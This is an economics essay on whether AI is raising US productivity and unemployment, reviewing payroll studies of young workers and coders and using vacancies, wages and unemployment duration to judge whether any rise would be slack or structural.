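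Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, did this calculation for 2024 and 2025 and found that total factor productivity was not the source of the growth in output per hour. For early 2026 he got a negative number. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), quotes him as saying that there had been no AI miracle. Mihov spoke in July, before the stronger figures for the second and third quarters came out. His method may also miss future gains, because companies pay for data centers before they earn much from them, so capital grows ahead of output.

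The same article gives a somewhat higher estimate from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Furman thinks AI may have added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019, which would be roughly a tenth of the extra growth over that period. He says most firms have not really applied AI. Some are spending hours working out how to use it without producing more, which lowers their productivity. Perhaps 10 percent have learned how to use it and have gained a lot.

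Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it leaves out the second half of a year in which AI systems improved quickly.

These low estimates are compatible with large gains in particular jobs. Jefferson's *AI and the Economy* (2025) cited a study in which AI tools helped customer support agents resolve 14 percent more issues per hour. It also cited a mid-2025 survey in which 46 percent of workers used generative AI at work and about a third of those, or about 15 percent of all workers, used it daily. If AI made the daily users 14 percent more productive in a third of their work, national output per hour would rise by about 0.7 percent.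 Over three years, that is a little over 0.2 points a year, which would be very hard to detect in data that the Bureau revises by more than that.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ far more than estimates of its effect so far. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers that use the same formula, which essentially multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that firms will profitably hand to AI by the average cost saving on those tasks. Daron Acemoglu put the share at 4.6 percent and the saving at 14.4 percent, for a total factor productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used more optimistic inputs and got a median of 0.68 percentage points *per year*, about ten times as much. Whether AI will cause a productivity boom depends largely on how many tasks it can do cheaply enough,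 and that number has been changing as the technology improves.

Furman expects labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. If the labor force grows by 0.5 percent, as in the worked example, even that increase would produce Cook's scenario only if the economy grew by less than 3 percent. With growth of 2.5 percent, unemployment would rise by only about half a point over a year.

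Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, has changed his view little. In November 2025 he said that AI had probably caused some of the recent changes in productivity growth and hiring, but that it was difficult to know how much. On 13 November 2026 he gave a speech on productivity puzzles and the wider economy, titled *New technology, old questions*. EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) reports that he still considers the timing and scale of AI's productivity gains uncertain, but that investment in AI was already adding to demand.

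Jefferson's earlier speech also directly challenges Cook's claim about slack. He argued that if firms use AI only to replace workers, the economy can produce at least as much as before with fewer people employed. One could therefore think of the displaced workers as slack until new jobs appear. Cook would have to answer that their unemployment is structural.

### The late 1990s

The best-known technology boom, in the late 1990s, offers little support for the idea that unemployment will rise. Productivity growth rose to about 3 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent in 1995 to 4.0 percent in 2000. The economy grew by more than 4 percent a year from 1997 to 2000, fast enough to employ a growing labor force despite the productivity gains.

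Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, described the start of the 1990s productivity boom in *The AI Moment?* (2026), a speech she gave a week before Cook's. In 1995 and 1996, companies were spending heavily on computers, but measured productivity showed no pickup. Standard models implied that the Fed should raise interest rates because the labor market was tightening. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, distrusted the productivity numbers and looked at data for individual industries and at what executives told him. Retailers were using inventory systems to keep less stock, trucking companies were using satellite navigation to cut down on empty trips, and manufacturers were designing products on computers and wasting less material. Greenspan concluded that productivity was rising and that the economy could grow faster without higher inflation. Later revisions to the data showed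 that productivity growth had begun to accelerate before 1995.

Daly concludes from this that the Fed should talk to businesses and study detailed data instead of waiting for the national totals. She also visited factories in those years, and the companies that went on to make lasting gains were redesigning how they worked, as factories had once done for electricity. She judged AI by the same test and found it useful but not yet transformative. Lenders, for example, were using it to check documents within a loan process that otherwise stayed the same.

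Greenspan's method gives a less encouraging result today. In 1996, the official figures were weak but companies' reports were strong. In early 2026, the official figures were respectable, but Daly cited a survey of more than 5,000 executives that found little effect of AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Companies' reports can also mislead, since firms that have spent a lot on a technology have reason to praise it.

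The 1990s also had advantages that an AI boom may lack. In her speech, Daly mentions deregulation, globalization, and stable food and energy prices, all of which helped the economy grow without much inflation. Computers may also have displaced fewer workers than AI will. Unemployment fell during the 1990s productivity boom, but it won't necessarily fall during one driven by AI.

### From 2001 to 2003

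After the boom ended, productivity grew even faster and unemployment went up. Gordon (2004), in *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation*, found that productivity grew considerably faster in 2000–2003 than in 1995–2000. Unemployment rose from 4.3 percent in March 2001 to 6.3 percent in June 2003, and payrolls shrank by more than 2 million jobs. The recession had officially ended in November 2001, so for a year and a half output grew while unemployment gradually rose.

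This period is the closer precedent for Cook's scenario, but it lacks the strong economic growth. The economy grew by only about 1 percent in 2001 and less than 2 percent in 2002. Because productivity was rising quickly, employers could meet this weak demand with fewer people. Economists have suggested that some of the productivity gain was a delayed benefit of the computers and software of the 1990s, as businesses learned to use them. Some of it probably came from severe cost-cutting after profits collapsed.

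Share prices had also crashed, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a series of accounting scandals had unsettled businesses, and manufacturers faced growing competition from China. Inflation stayed low even as the Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1 percent, which suggests that much of the unemployment was slack. An official who looked only at fast productivity growth and rising unemployment could have wrongly decided that rate cuts would mainly raise inflation.

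## Looking for AI job losses in the labor data

Cook's scenario requires AI to eliminate jobs faster than displaced workers find new ones. Researchers have found little sign of this in the US economy as a whole. Several have found weaker hiring of young people in the occupations where AI can do the most, but they disagree about how much of this AI caused.

Job losses from AI are hard to isolate because of when generative AI became popular. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that popularized it, in November 2022. The Fed had started raising interest rates in March of that year, technology companies were about to cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and a tax change had just made software development more expensive. Each of these three changes could reduce hiring in many of the same jobs that AI could affect. Researchers therefore compare workers who are more and less exposed to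 AI, and look for differences that the other causes cannot explain.

### Scoring how exposed each occupation is

Many studies use a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They had people and the AI model GPT-4 rate the tasks in a government database of occupations. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. The usual version of the score is:

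β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up by itself, and E2 is the share that would also need extra software. An occupation's score is E1 plus half of E2, so one with 20 tasks, 8 of the first kind and 6 of the second, scores 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. Researchers rank occupations by score and usually split them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

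The score measures what AI could do, based on ratings by people and an early model, GPT-4. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) point out that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it included almost nothing about how people would use such tools. They prefer to look at actual use. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index that matches conversations with its Claude models to occupational tasks. In the first release, more than a third of the conversations concerned computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4 percent of workers. The index covers only one company's users and cannot identify jobs that AI has yet to reach.

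Crane and Soto used each of the two exposure measures to identify the most exposed fifth of employment, and only about half of the jobs on one list were also on the other. Two careful studies can therefore disagree just because they define exposure differently. Coders are an exception, because nearly all of them fall in the top fifth under both measures.

Neither measure of exposure shows by itself whether AI replaces workers or helps them. For example, an accountant who works twice as fast with AI might lose hours or win more clients.

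### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP. ADP runs payroll for companies that together employ more than 26 million people. The August 2026 version of the study follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The sample is large enough to track narrow groups, such as software developers in their early twenties, for which national surveys have too few respondents.

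Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left the exposed occupations 19 percent behind the rest (89 jobs versus 110 for every 100 at the start), up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the study does not support the idea of widespread job loss.

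The gap for young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of these jobs.

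Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI matters. Anthropic's index separates conversations in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it together. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where people handed over tasks more often, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations. The effect was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Working together with AI had no such association with job losses. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why interest rates would produce this pattern.

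### Other explanations for the gap

The table shows how much the estimate changes when the researchers allow for other differences between occupations. Each figure compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth for the same age group in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
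|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

With all three controls, the margin of error is about 11 points in either direction, so the true gap could be zero.

**Interest rates.** The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet think the Fed did more than AI to hurt young workers. In a slowdown, firms stop hiring and fewer people quit, which closes off the usual ways into a career, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Fed started raising rates but before ChatGPT came out. However, controlling for interest rates hardly changes the estimate in the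 table, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on a software company or a consultancy. This rival explanation matters most for Cook's argument because unemployment caused by high interest rates is slack, and rate cuts could reduce it.

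**Over-hiring.** Office work held up in 2020 while restaurants and shops closed, so young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards.

**Taxes.** From 2022, companies had to spread tax deductions for software development over several years instead of taking them at once. The change cannot explain much of the gap, because the gap is similar when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations. The gap also widened in the year after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

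Controlling for the share of college graduates halves the estimate. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimate is closer to the truth. If the job market for graduates weakened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. We can't tell from the data which is right, because in the least exposed fifth, no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation have degrees.

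**A general hiring freeze** unrelated to AI would sharply reduce young workers' employment in exposed jobs. Many of these jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and young workers' employment depends heavily on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

The researchers also compared workers within the same firm in the same month, to rule out the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for struggling companies. The results are in the same direction, but they are imprecise and changed noticeably when the researchers improved their data. Earlier versions of the study emphasized these adjusted estimates most. The new version leads with the unadjusted 19 percent, which is easier to understand but could more easily reflect other causes.

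### Evidence from the whole country

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13 points in the ADP data but by only about 2 points in the survey, too little to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at more than 20 points. The results differed most in education, health and public administration. The payroll study therefore seems a better guide to office employers than to the whole economy. Some young people whom ADP's larger clients didn't hire may also have gone to small firms outside the sample.

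The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, took a broader approach and found no clear effect of AI. Its researchers measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most threatened occupations should have shrunk as a share of employment. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers describe the result as broad stability. Martha Gimbel, one of the researchers, blamed the weak job market on a slowing economy, an aging population and lower immigration, according to Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025).

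The Yale and ADP findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 20 percent shortfall among those exposed young workers would be only about 1 percent of all jobs, which a measure of the whole occupational mix could easily miss. The Yale figures also end in the summer of 2025, and the ADP gap has grown since.

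Government records offer some support for the payroll study. In a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries right after ChatGPT appeared. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) adds that some of these trends may have begun earlier. ChatGPT was also too new and too limited in late 2022 to have replaced many people within weeks, so such an immediate fall in hiring also gives reason to doubt that AI caused it.

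In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens tried to separate the effect of AI on young people's employment from the effect of a general shortage of job openings. They related young people's employment to the number of openings in each state and month, and to the demand for AI skills in online job postings. Between April 2023 and late 2025, the shortage of openings added 2.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds, while employers' growing demand for AI skills added 1.1 points, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Gen Z’s meager job prospects may not have AI to blame*.

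That division is imprecise. If AI allows a firm to do without junior staff, the firm posts fewer openings, which the method counts as general job scarcity. The 1.1 points reflect employers looking for people who can use AI, rather than AI taking over their work. Job postings are also becoming a less reliable guide to hiring. Emma Wiles and John Horton found that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

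### Coders

Cook's main example of falling demand for labor was coding. Crane and Soto define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, which covers about 3.7 percent of all workers. They follow coders in the monthly household survey from 2015 to January 2026. The number of coders grew by 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 percent a year since. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the staff, growth fell from about 6 percent a year to roughly zero.

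Part of this slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders were doing badly. To remove that part, Crane and Soto estimate how fast coder employment would have grown if each industry had kept the same mix of staff:

expected coder growth = sum over industries of (industry's share of coders × growth of its other jobs)

Suppose 60 percent of coders work in an industry growing by 2 percent a year and 40 percent in one shrinking by 1 percent. Coder employment should then grow by 1.2 − 0.4, or 0.8 percent. If it grows more slowly, coders must be becoming a smaller share of the workers in those industries. Crane and Soto find that something specific to coders has slowed their employment growth by about 3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release.

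AI is the obvious candidate, but the method would also pick up any other change that specifically affected coders, such as the tax change, which applied to software development in every industry. The figures also don't fully support Cook's statement that demand for coders had fallen. Demand grew more slowly, but the number of coders was still rising at the start of 2026. Employment did fall among the youngest software developers, according to the ADP records.

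Coding jobs could still recover. TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, argues that automation makes software cheaper and better, so customers want more of it. If AI doubles each coder's output and the price halves, employment holds steady as long as customers buy twice as much software. Crane and Soto think such growth in demand is more likely in the long run, after businesses have had time to develop new products, but Cook was concerned about the years before that happens.

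### Recent graduates

Job prospects for recent graduates, Cook's other example, have clearly worsened. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) reports longer job searches, higher unemployment and lower employment among them. The share of new graduates with jobs has dropped by 3.2 percentage points, according to Capital Analytics Associates' *Low-hire, low-fire market still strains young workers*, while the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs has hardly changed since April 2023.

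But graduates are a poor test of AI's effect. They don't have jobs yet, so they are among the first to suffer from slow hiring, whatever its cause. They also go into work that both AI and the wider white-collar slump would affect. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, about 63 percent of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 were in professional, management, business or financial occupations in 2026, compared with 17 percent of young workers without degrees. Some of those occupations, such as nursing and teaching, are much harder to automate than others.

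*Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, argues that AI is unlikely to be what is harming young people. It points to slower wage growth, fewer people quitting their jobs, and interest rates that were probably still holding the economy back. These are signs of weak demand for workers in general. If weak demand is the main cause, graduates' unemployment is partly slack, and Cook's own example counts against her argument.

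### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a larger estimate in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026), the report's main finding is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

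The researchers attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. They say AI may be a cause, but that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may also have contributed.

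Comparing employment with an earlier trend is simple, but the result depends heavily on the trend. Assuming that white-collar employment would have grown just 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 lowers the estimate of missing jobs by nearly half a million. There is good reason to expect slower growth, since the population is aging and immigration has fallen. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, made a similar comparison for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, and estimated twice as many missing jobs.

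These industries normally add jobs outside recessions, but they cut jobs on net over the three years to early 2026, and the cuts began long before AI threatened widespread losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). AI may have prolonged the slump, but it probably did not start it.

### What employers report

Few employers report that AI has cut jobs, and they know more about their own decisions than anyone who infers them from payrolls. Barr (2026), a Fed governor, reviewed several surveys in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy*, a speech he gave a week before Cook's. In December 2025, 17 percent of businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In a New York Fed survey, some firms that used AI had reduced their hiring plans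 and a few had laid people off, but far more planned to retrain their staff. Barr also cited a study that found small overall effects on employment, as AI took over some tasks but workers moved to others and their firms expanded elsewhere.

Small firms report even less change. In a May speech at Stanford, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026), Cook cited the Fed's 2025 Small Business Credit Survey, in which the vast majority of respondents said that AI had not changed their labor costs. She concluded that there was no conclusive evidence yet of AI-related job losses coming before job gains, and in September she still considered the evidence of disruption limited.

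The small-business survey is weak evidence about the economy as a whole, because large firms use AI more. Its question about labor costs could also miss the effect other researchers have found. A firm that had planned to hire an assistant and bought an AI subscription instead has the same payroll as before, so its owner could truthfully report no change in labor costs. Surveys can also overstate AI's effect, because an executive who stopped hiring when sales were poor may prefer to cite AI, which sounds better to investors.

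Employers' answers fit the payroll evidence in one respect. Axios reports that employers generally deny AI is causing widespread layoffs but cite it as one reason for holding off on hiring.

### Why missing hires are hard to see

Suppose a company has 100 junior analysts, and 20 of them leave or are promoted every year. If the company uses AI to do some of their work and replaces only 10, it has 90 junior analysts after a year without laying anyone off. The ten people it would otherwise have hired don't know they missed out on a job, and some may still be in college.

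The usual warning signs would not show a drop in hiring. Layoff figures leave out jobs that nobody filled. New claims for unemployment insurance come from people who have lost jobs, and a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. In May, Cook cited low and stable claims as a sign of a steady labor market. They are good evidence against a wave of layoffs, but they provide little information about hiring.

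The hiring rate falls when firms stop replacing workers who leave, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't break it down by age or occupation. The rate fell for many reasons after 2022, and the overall rate doesn't show whether AI was one of them.

Unemployment claims data may still be useful if people start losing existing jobs to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California's claims by Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI. California has many technology companies, so the same pattern may appear later in other states, or California may just be unusual.

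If people who aren't hired give up looking or go to graduate school, they lower participation instead of raising unemployment. So far, most young people without jobs seem to be still looking. The employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, and Rodgers and Kassens found that this showed up mainly as higher unemployment rather than lower participation, CIO Dive reports.

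### How much unemployment AI could explain

Even generous estimates of AI's effect on jobs are small compared with a labor force of about 171 million. If AI has slowed growth in the number of coders by 3 percentage points a year, there were about half a million fewer coding jobs by January 2026 than there would have been without it. If everyone who would have held those jobs were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.3 points higher. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, which include many of the same coding jobs, would add about 0.9 points, close to the one-point rise in the worked example. But that figure assumes that AI caused the whole gap and that nobody found other work.

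National unemployment fell over the year to November 2026, and the rest of the economy has added far more jobs than white-collar employers have cut. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) similarly argues that the most threatened jobs are a small share of the total. AI could be raising unemployment by a few tenths of a point without anyone being able to detect it in the national rate.

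The evidence supports Cook's claim that AI is reducing demand for some workers, most convincingly for young people in office jobs and for coders. It does not yet support her claim that this will raise unemployment across the economy. Cook also expected more churn, with people losing jobs and searching for new ones, but since 2022 both hiring and departures have slowed.

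## Deciding whether a rise in unemployment is slack

Growth figures alone cannot show whether new unemployment is slack. In the worked economy, output grew by 3 percent while unemployment rose from 4.3 to 5.3 percent, and two very different accounts fit those numbers. Suppose the economy began the year with no slack, so that u* was also 4.3 percent. Potential output then grows at about this rate:

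potential growth ≈ productivity growth + labor force growth − rise in u*

The last term is there because a higher natural rate means a smaller share of the labor force can work without raising inflation.

| | u* is still 4.3% | u* has risen to 5.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Potential growth | 3.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 4% | 3.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 3% |
| Actual growth | 3% | 3% |
| Output gap | about −1% | 0 |
| Unemployment above u* | 1 point | 0 |

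If u* has not moved, the economy could have produced 1 percent more, and ten of every thousand people in the labor force are out of work because spending is too low. If u* has risen by one percentage point, the extra unemployment is all structural. Rate cuts would put people to work in the first case and mainly raise prices in the second. An official cannot determine which case applies from output, productivity and unemployment, because those figures are the same in both columns.

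Cook's conclusion therefore also requires that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment (u*), which a productivity boom alone does not establish. If u* is unchanged, each extra point of productivity growth adds a point to potential output, and slack increases if sales don't keep up. This is the reasoning behind Jefferson's remark that one could think of displaced workers as slack. It may also be that only part of the rise in unemployment is slack. For example, if u* has risen to 4.8 percent, half of the new unemployment is slack.

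### How AI could raise the natural rate

Barr stated the missing premise in his February speech. If AI permanently reduced the demand for many kinds of jobs, he said, unemployment could be higher "even when the economy is healthy and operating close to its potential". He described three ways AI might develop, with different implications for slack.

In the first scenario, businesses adopt AI gradually, perhaps a little faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Productivity grows as fast as it did in the late 1990s or faster. Unemployment might rise somewhat at first because workers have the wrong skills, but education and training adjust, and many people keep their jobs or find new ones. u* rises a little and then falls back. Barr thought the research up to February 2026 fitted this scenario best.

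In the second, a "jobless boom", AI agents replace many professional and service workers, robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport, and layoffs soar. Unemployment is widespread at first. Later, participation falls because employers have no use for a large share of the population. This is the strongest case for a big rise in u*, but it could include slack too. Barr warned that the gains might go to a small group of owners. Cook similarly said that greater inequality could lower the neutral rate. Wealthy people save more of their income, so spending could fall short of what the economy can produce.

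In Barr's third scenario, AI stalls for lack of training data, electricity or capital. AI systems have kept improving quickly since he spoke, so a stall now seems more likely to come from a shortage of electricity or capital than of data. If investment collapsed, builders and equipment makers would lose customers, and lenders might lose money. The resulting unemployment would be ordinary slack, even though it began with AI.

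AI could raise u* in several ways. The most direct is mismatch, as when displaced coders aren't qualified for open nursing jobs. Even people who can change occupations may take a long time to do it, since retraining is slow and a displaced coder may hold out for a job at the old salary. People who search for a long time can also lose skills and contacts, so unemployment that began as slack can become structural. Barr cited research showing that people who start work in a weak labor market can earn less for years.

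Cook put most weight on another mechanism, that jobs may disappear before new ones replace them. This mechanism fits the definition of structural unemployment least well. If there are too few jobs, extra spending might create more. The unemployment is structural only if displaced workers can't do, or won't take, the jobs that the spending would create. Some of those jobs, in restaurants, warehouses or home care, need little training. A coder who took one would no longer be unemployed, though probably much worse off.

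A rough formula gives the scale of displacement that Cook's case would require:

added unemployment = share of the labor force displaced each year × years each person takes to find work

To raise the unemployment rate by one percentage point, AI would have to displace 1 percent of the labor force every year, about 1.7 million people, and each would have to spend a year out of work. If they found jobs in six months, the rise would be half a point. Displacing 1.7 million people a year means displacing about 140,000 a month. The monthly layoff rate was 1 percent of jobs in October, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), and displacement on this scale would raise it only to about 1.1 percent. The displacement would be much easier to see in how long people stay unemployed.

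### Vacancies and the Beveridge curve

Job vacancies offer one of the better ways to tell slack from structural unemployment. Unemployment rises in both cases, but firms advertise fewer jobs when spending weakens, while vacancies stay open when workers don't suit the available jobs. The Beveridge curve plots the unemployment rate against the vacancy rate. A fall in demand moves the economy along the curve, toward fewer vacancies and more unemployment. Worse matching between workers and jobs shifts the curve outward, so that any vacancy rate comes with more unemployment.

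A simple model shows how large the difference would be. Let *v* be the vacancy rate, and suppose that the number of unemployed people who find jobs each month depends on both rates. The earlier condition for steady unemployment then becomes:

s × (1 − u) = A × √(u × v)

As before, *s* is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, and *A* measures how well the labor market matches workers to jobs. In this example, *s* is 1.2 percent, unemployment starts at 4.3 percent and vacancies start at 4.6 percent. If weak demand then raises unemployment to 5.3 percent, vacancies must fall to about 3.7 percent. If worse matching causes the same rise, vacancies can stay at 4.6 percent and *A* falls by about 11 percent. The square root is a convenient assumption, and a rise in layoffs would also shift the curve outward. But if the vacancy rate fell by nearly a percentage point, the drop would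 be large enough to see.

By this test, the past year's changes look like changes in demand. In December 2025, the vacancy rate was 4.0 percent and unemployment was 4.4 percent. By October 2026, the vacancy rate had risen to 4.6 percent, the highest since May 2024, and unemployment had fallen to 4.1 percent. In the model, matching would have changed by only 3 or 4 percent between those dates. Some of the unemployment in late 2025 was therefore probably slack that has since disappeared, although the shrinking labor force also helped lower the unemployment rate.

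### What each indicator should show

Comparing several series helps because no single one can settle the question. The table gives what each should show if unemployment rises because of slack and if it rises for structural reasons, along with recent American figures. The figures on vacancies and quits come from Irwin, those on the unemployed from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the pay figure from Rainey. The inflation figure is an estimate by the Fed's chairman, Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*.

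| Indicator | Slack | Structural unemployment | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage growth | Slows in most jobs | Holds up where workers are scarce | 3.0% over the year to November |
| Vacancies and unemployment | Vacancies fall as unemployment rises | Vacancies stay high as unemployment rises | Vacancies 4.6%, unemployment 4.1% in October |
| Quits | Fall across the economy | Fall mainly in shrinking occupations | 2.1% a month in October, slightly down |
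| Length of unemployment | Rises in a slump, then falls as hiring recovers | Stays high even when hiring is strong | 27.6% out of work for 27 weeks or more in October |
| Spread across occupations | Wide | Concentrated in the jobs AI can do | 2.1% in management and professional jobs, 3.9% overall, before seasonal adjustment |
| PCE inflation | Falls | Stays steady, or rises if spending is pushed up | About 3.6% over the year to August |

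Unemployment has not risen, so these readings describe the starting point, and they conflict. There were 7.7 million job openings in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and 7.1 million unemployed people. Warsh said in September that claims for unemployment benefits were consistent with full employment. Those figures suggest little slack.

Pay suggests more slack. It rose less than prices, which Rainey reports went up 3.7 percent over roughly the same period. Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, so the labor cost of each unit of output rose only about 1 percent. Part-time work also suggests slack. In October, 4.8 million people were working part time because they couldn't get full-time hours, 339,000 more than in September, and the increase was due to slow business. The Bureau's broadest measure of underused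 labor, which includes these people and some who have stopped looking for work, was 7.9 percent. That was the same as in June, so a single month's jump in part-time work may not mean much.

High inflation is normally good evidence against slack, but it is hard to interpret now because tariffs and rising commodity prices can push inflation up even while people are idle. Barr blamed tariffs for much of the rise in goods prices in 2025, and Warsh pointed to rising commodity prices in 2026.

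How long people stay unemployed is the best sign of a structural problem. In the first nine months of 2025, the long-term share of the unemployed ranged from 20.4 to 25.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-term unemployed accounted for 23.6 percent of all unemployed people* (2025). That share is now higher, although unemployment is lower. Half of the unemployed in October had been looking for less than 12 weeks, but the average was 27 weeks, so a minority had been looking for a very long time. But slow hiring for any reason would have a similar effect, and the figures don't show which occupations these people came from.

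The occupational figures give Cook's case little support so far. Unemployment in October was 2.3 percent in financial activities and 3.4 percent in professional and business services, both below the overall rate. It was 6.4 percent in the information industry, which includes software publishing, but that was only 171,000 unemployed people. There are no rates from a year earlier for comparison because a government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025. The occupational table also leaves out most of the early-career people Cook worried about, because it lists the unemployed by their previous occupation and graduates who have never worked don't have one. About 780,000 unemployed people are not listed under any occupation, and nearly all of them are looking for a first job.

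### How AI could make the signals misleading

The Beveridge curve could wrongly suggest slack if firms respond to AI by cutting vacancies instead of staff. Suppose an accounting firm stops advertising for trainees because software now does their work. Vacancies fall, graduates stay unemployed, and the economy seems to move along the curve, just as it would if the firm had lost clients. An official would see slack, although extra spending might create no jobs at the firm.

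AI could also inflate vacancies by leading employers to post jobs they don't seriously intend to fill, as Wiles and Horton found it can. That would shift the Beveridge curve outward and make unemployment look structural when it is not. Irwin's figures for October could reflect this. Openings rose by 214,000 from September while the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent. Finance and insurance added 162,000 openings and professional and business services added 108,000, so these white-collar fields more than accounted for the increase. Employers may want more people in the fields where AI is supposed to be replacing them, or they may be posting more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. It will take several more months of hiring data to tell which.

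Wages are also an imperfect measure of slack. When a firm stops hiring junior workers, its average pay goes up even if nobody gets a raise, which makes the labor market look tighter than it is. But people who fear that AI could replace them may hesitate to ask for a raise or quit. Slow wage growth and few quits would then look like slack even if there were none.

Such fear could even lower u*. If workers demand smaller raises at any given unemployment rate, the economy can sustain lower unemployment without higher inflation. Greenspan gave this explanation in the 1990s, arguing that job insecurity was holding wages down. This effect would work against Cook's premise, and nobody knows whether it would outweigh the effect of mismatch.

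Inflation can also be a misleading sign of slack. AI may reduce firms' costs, which would lower inflation without any slack. Barr also noted that data centers could push up electricity prices if the power grid can't keep up, which would raise inflation even with many people out of work.

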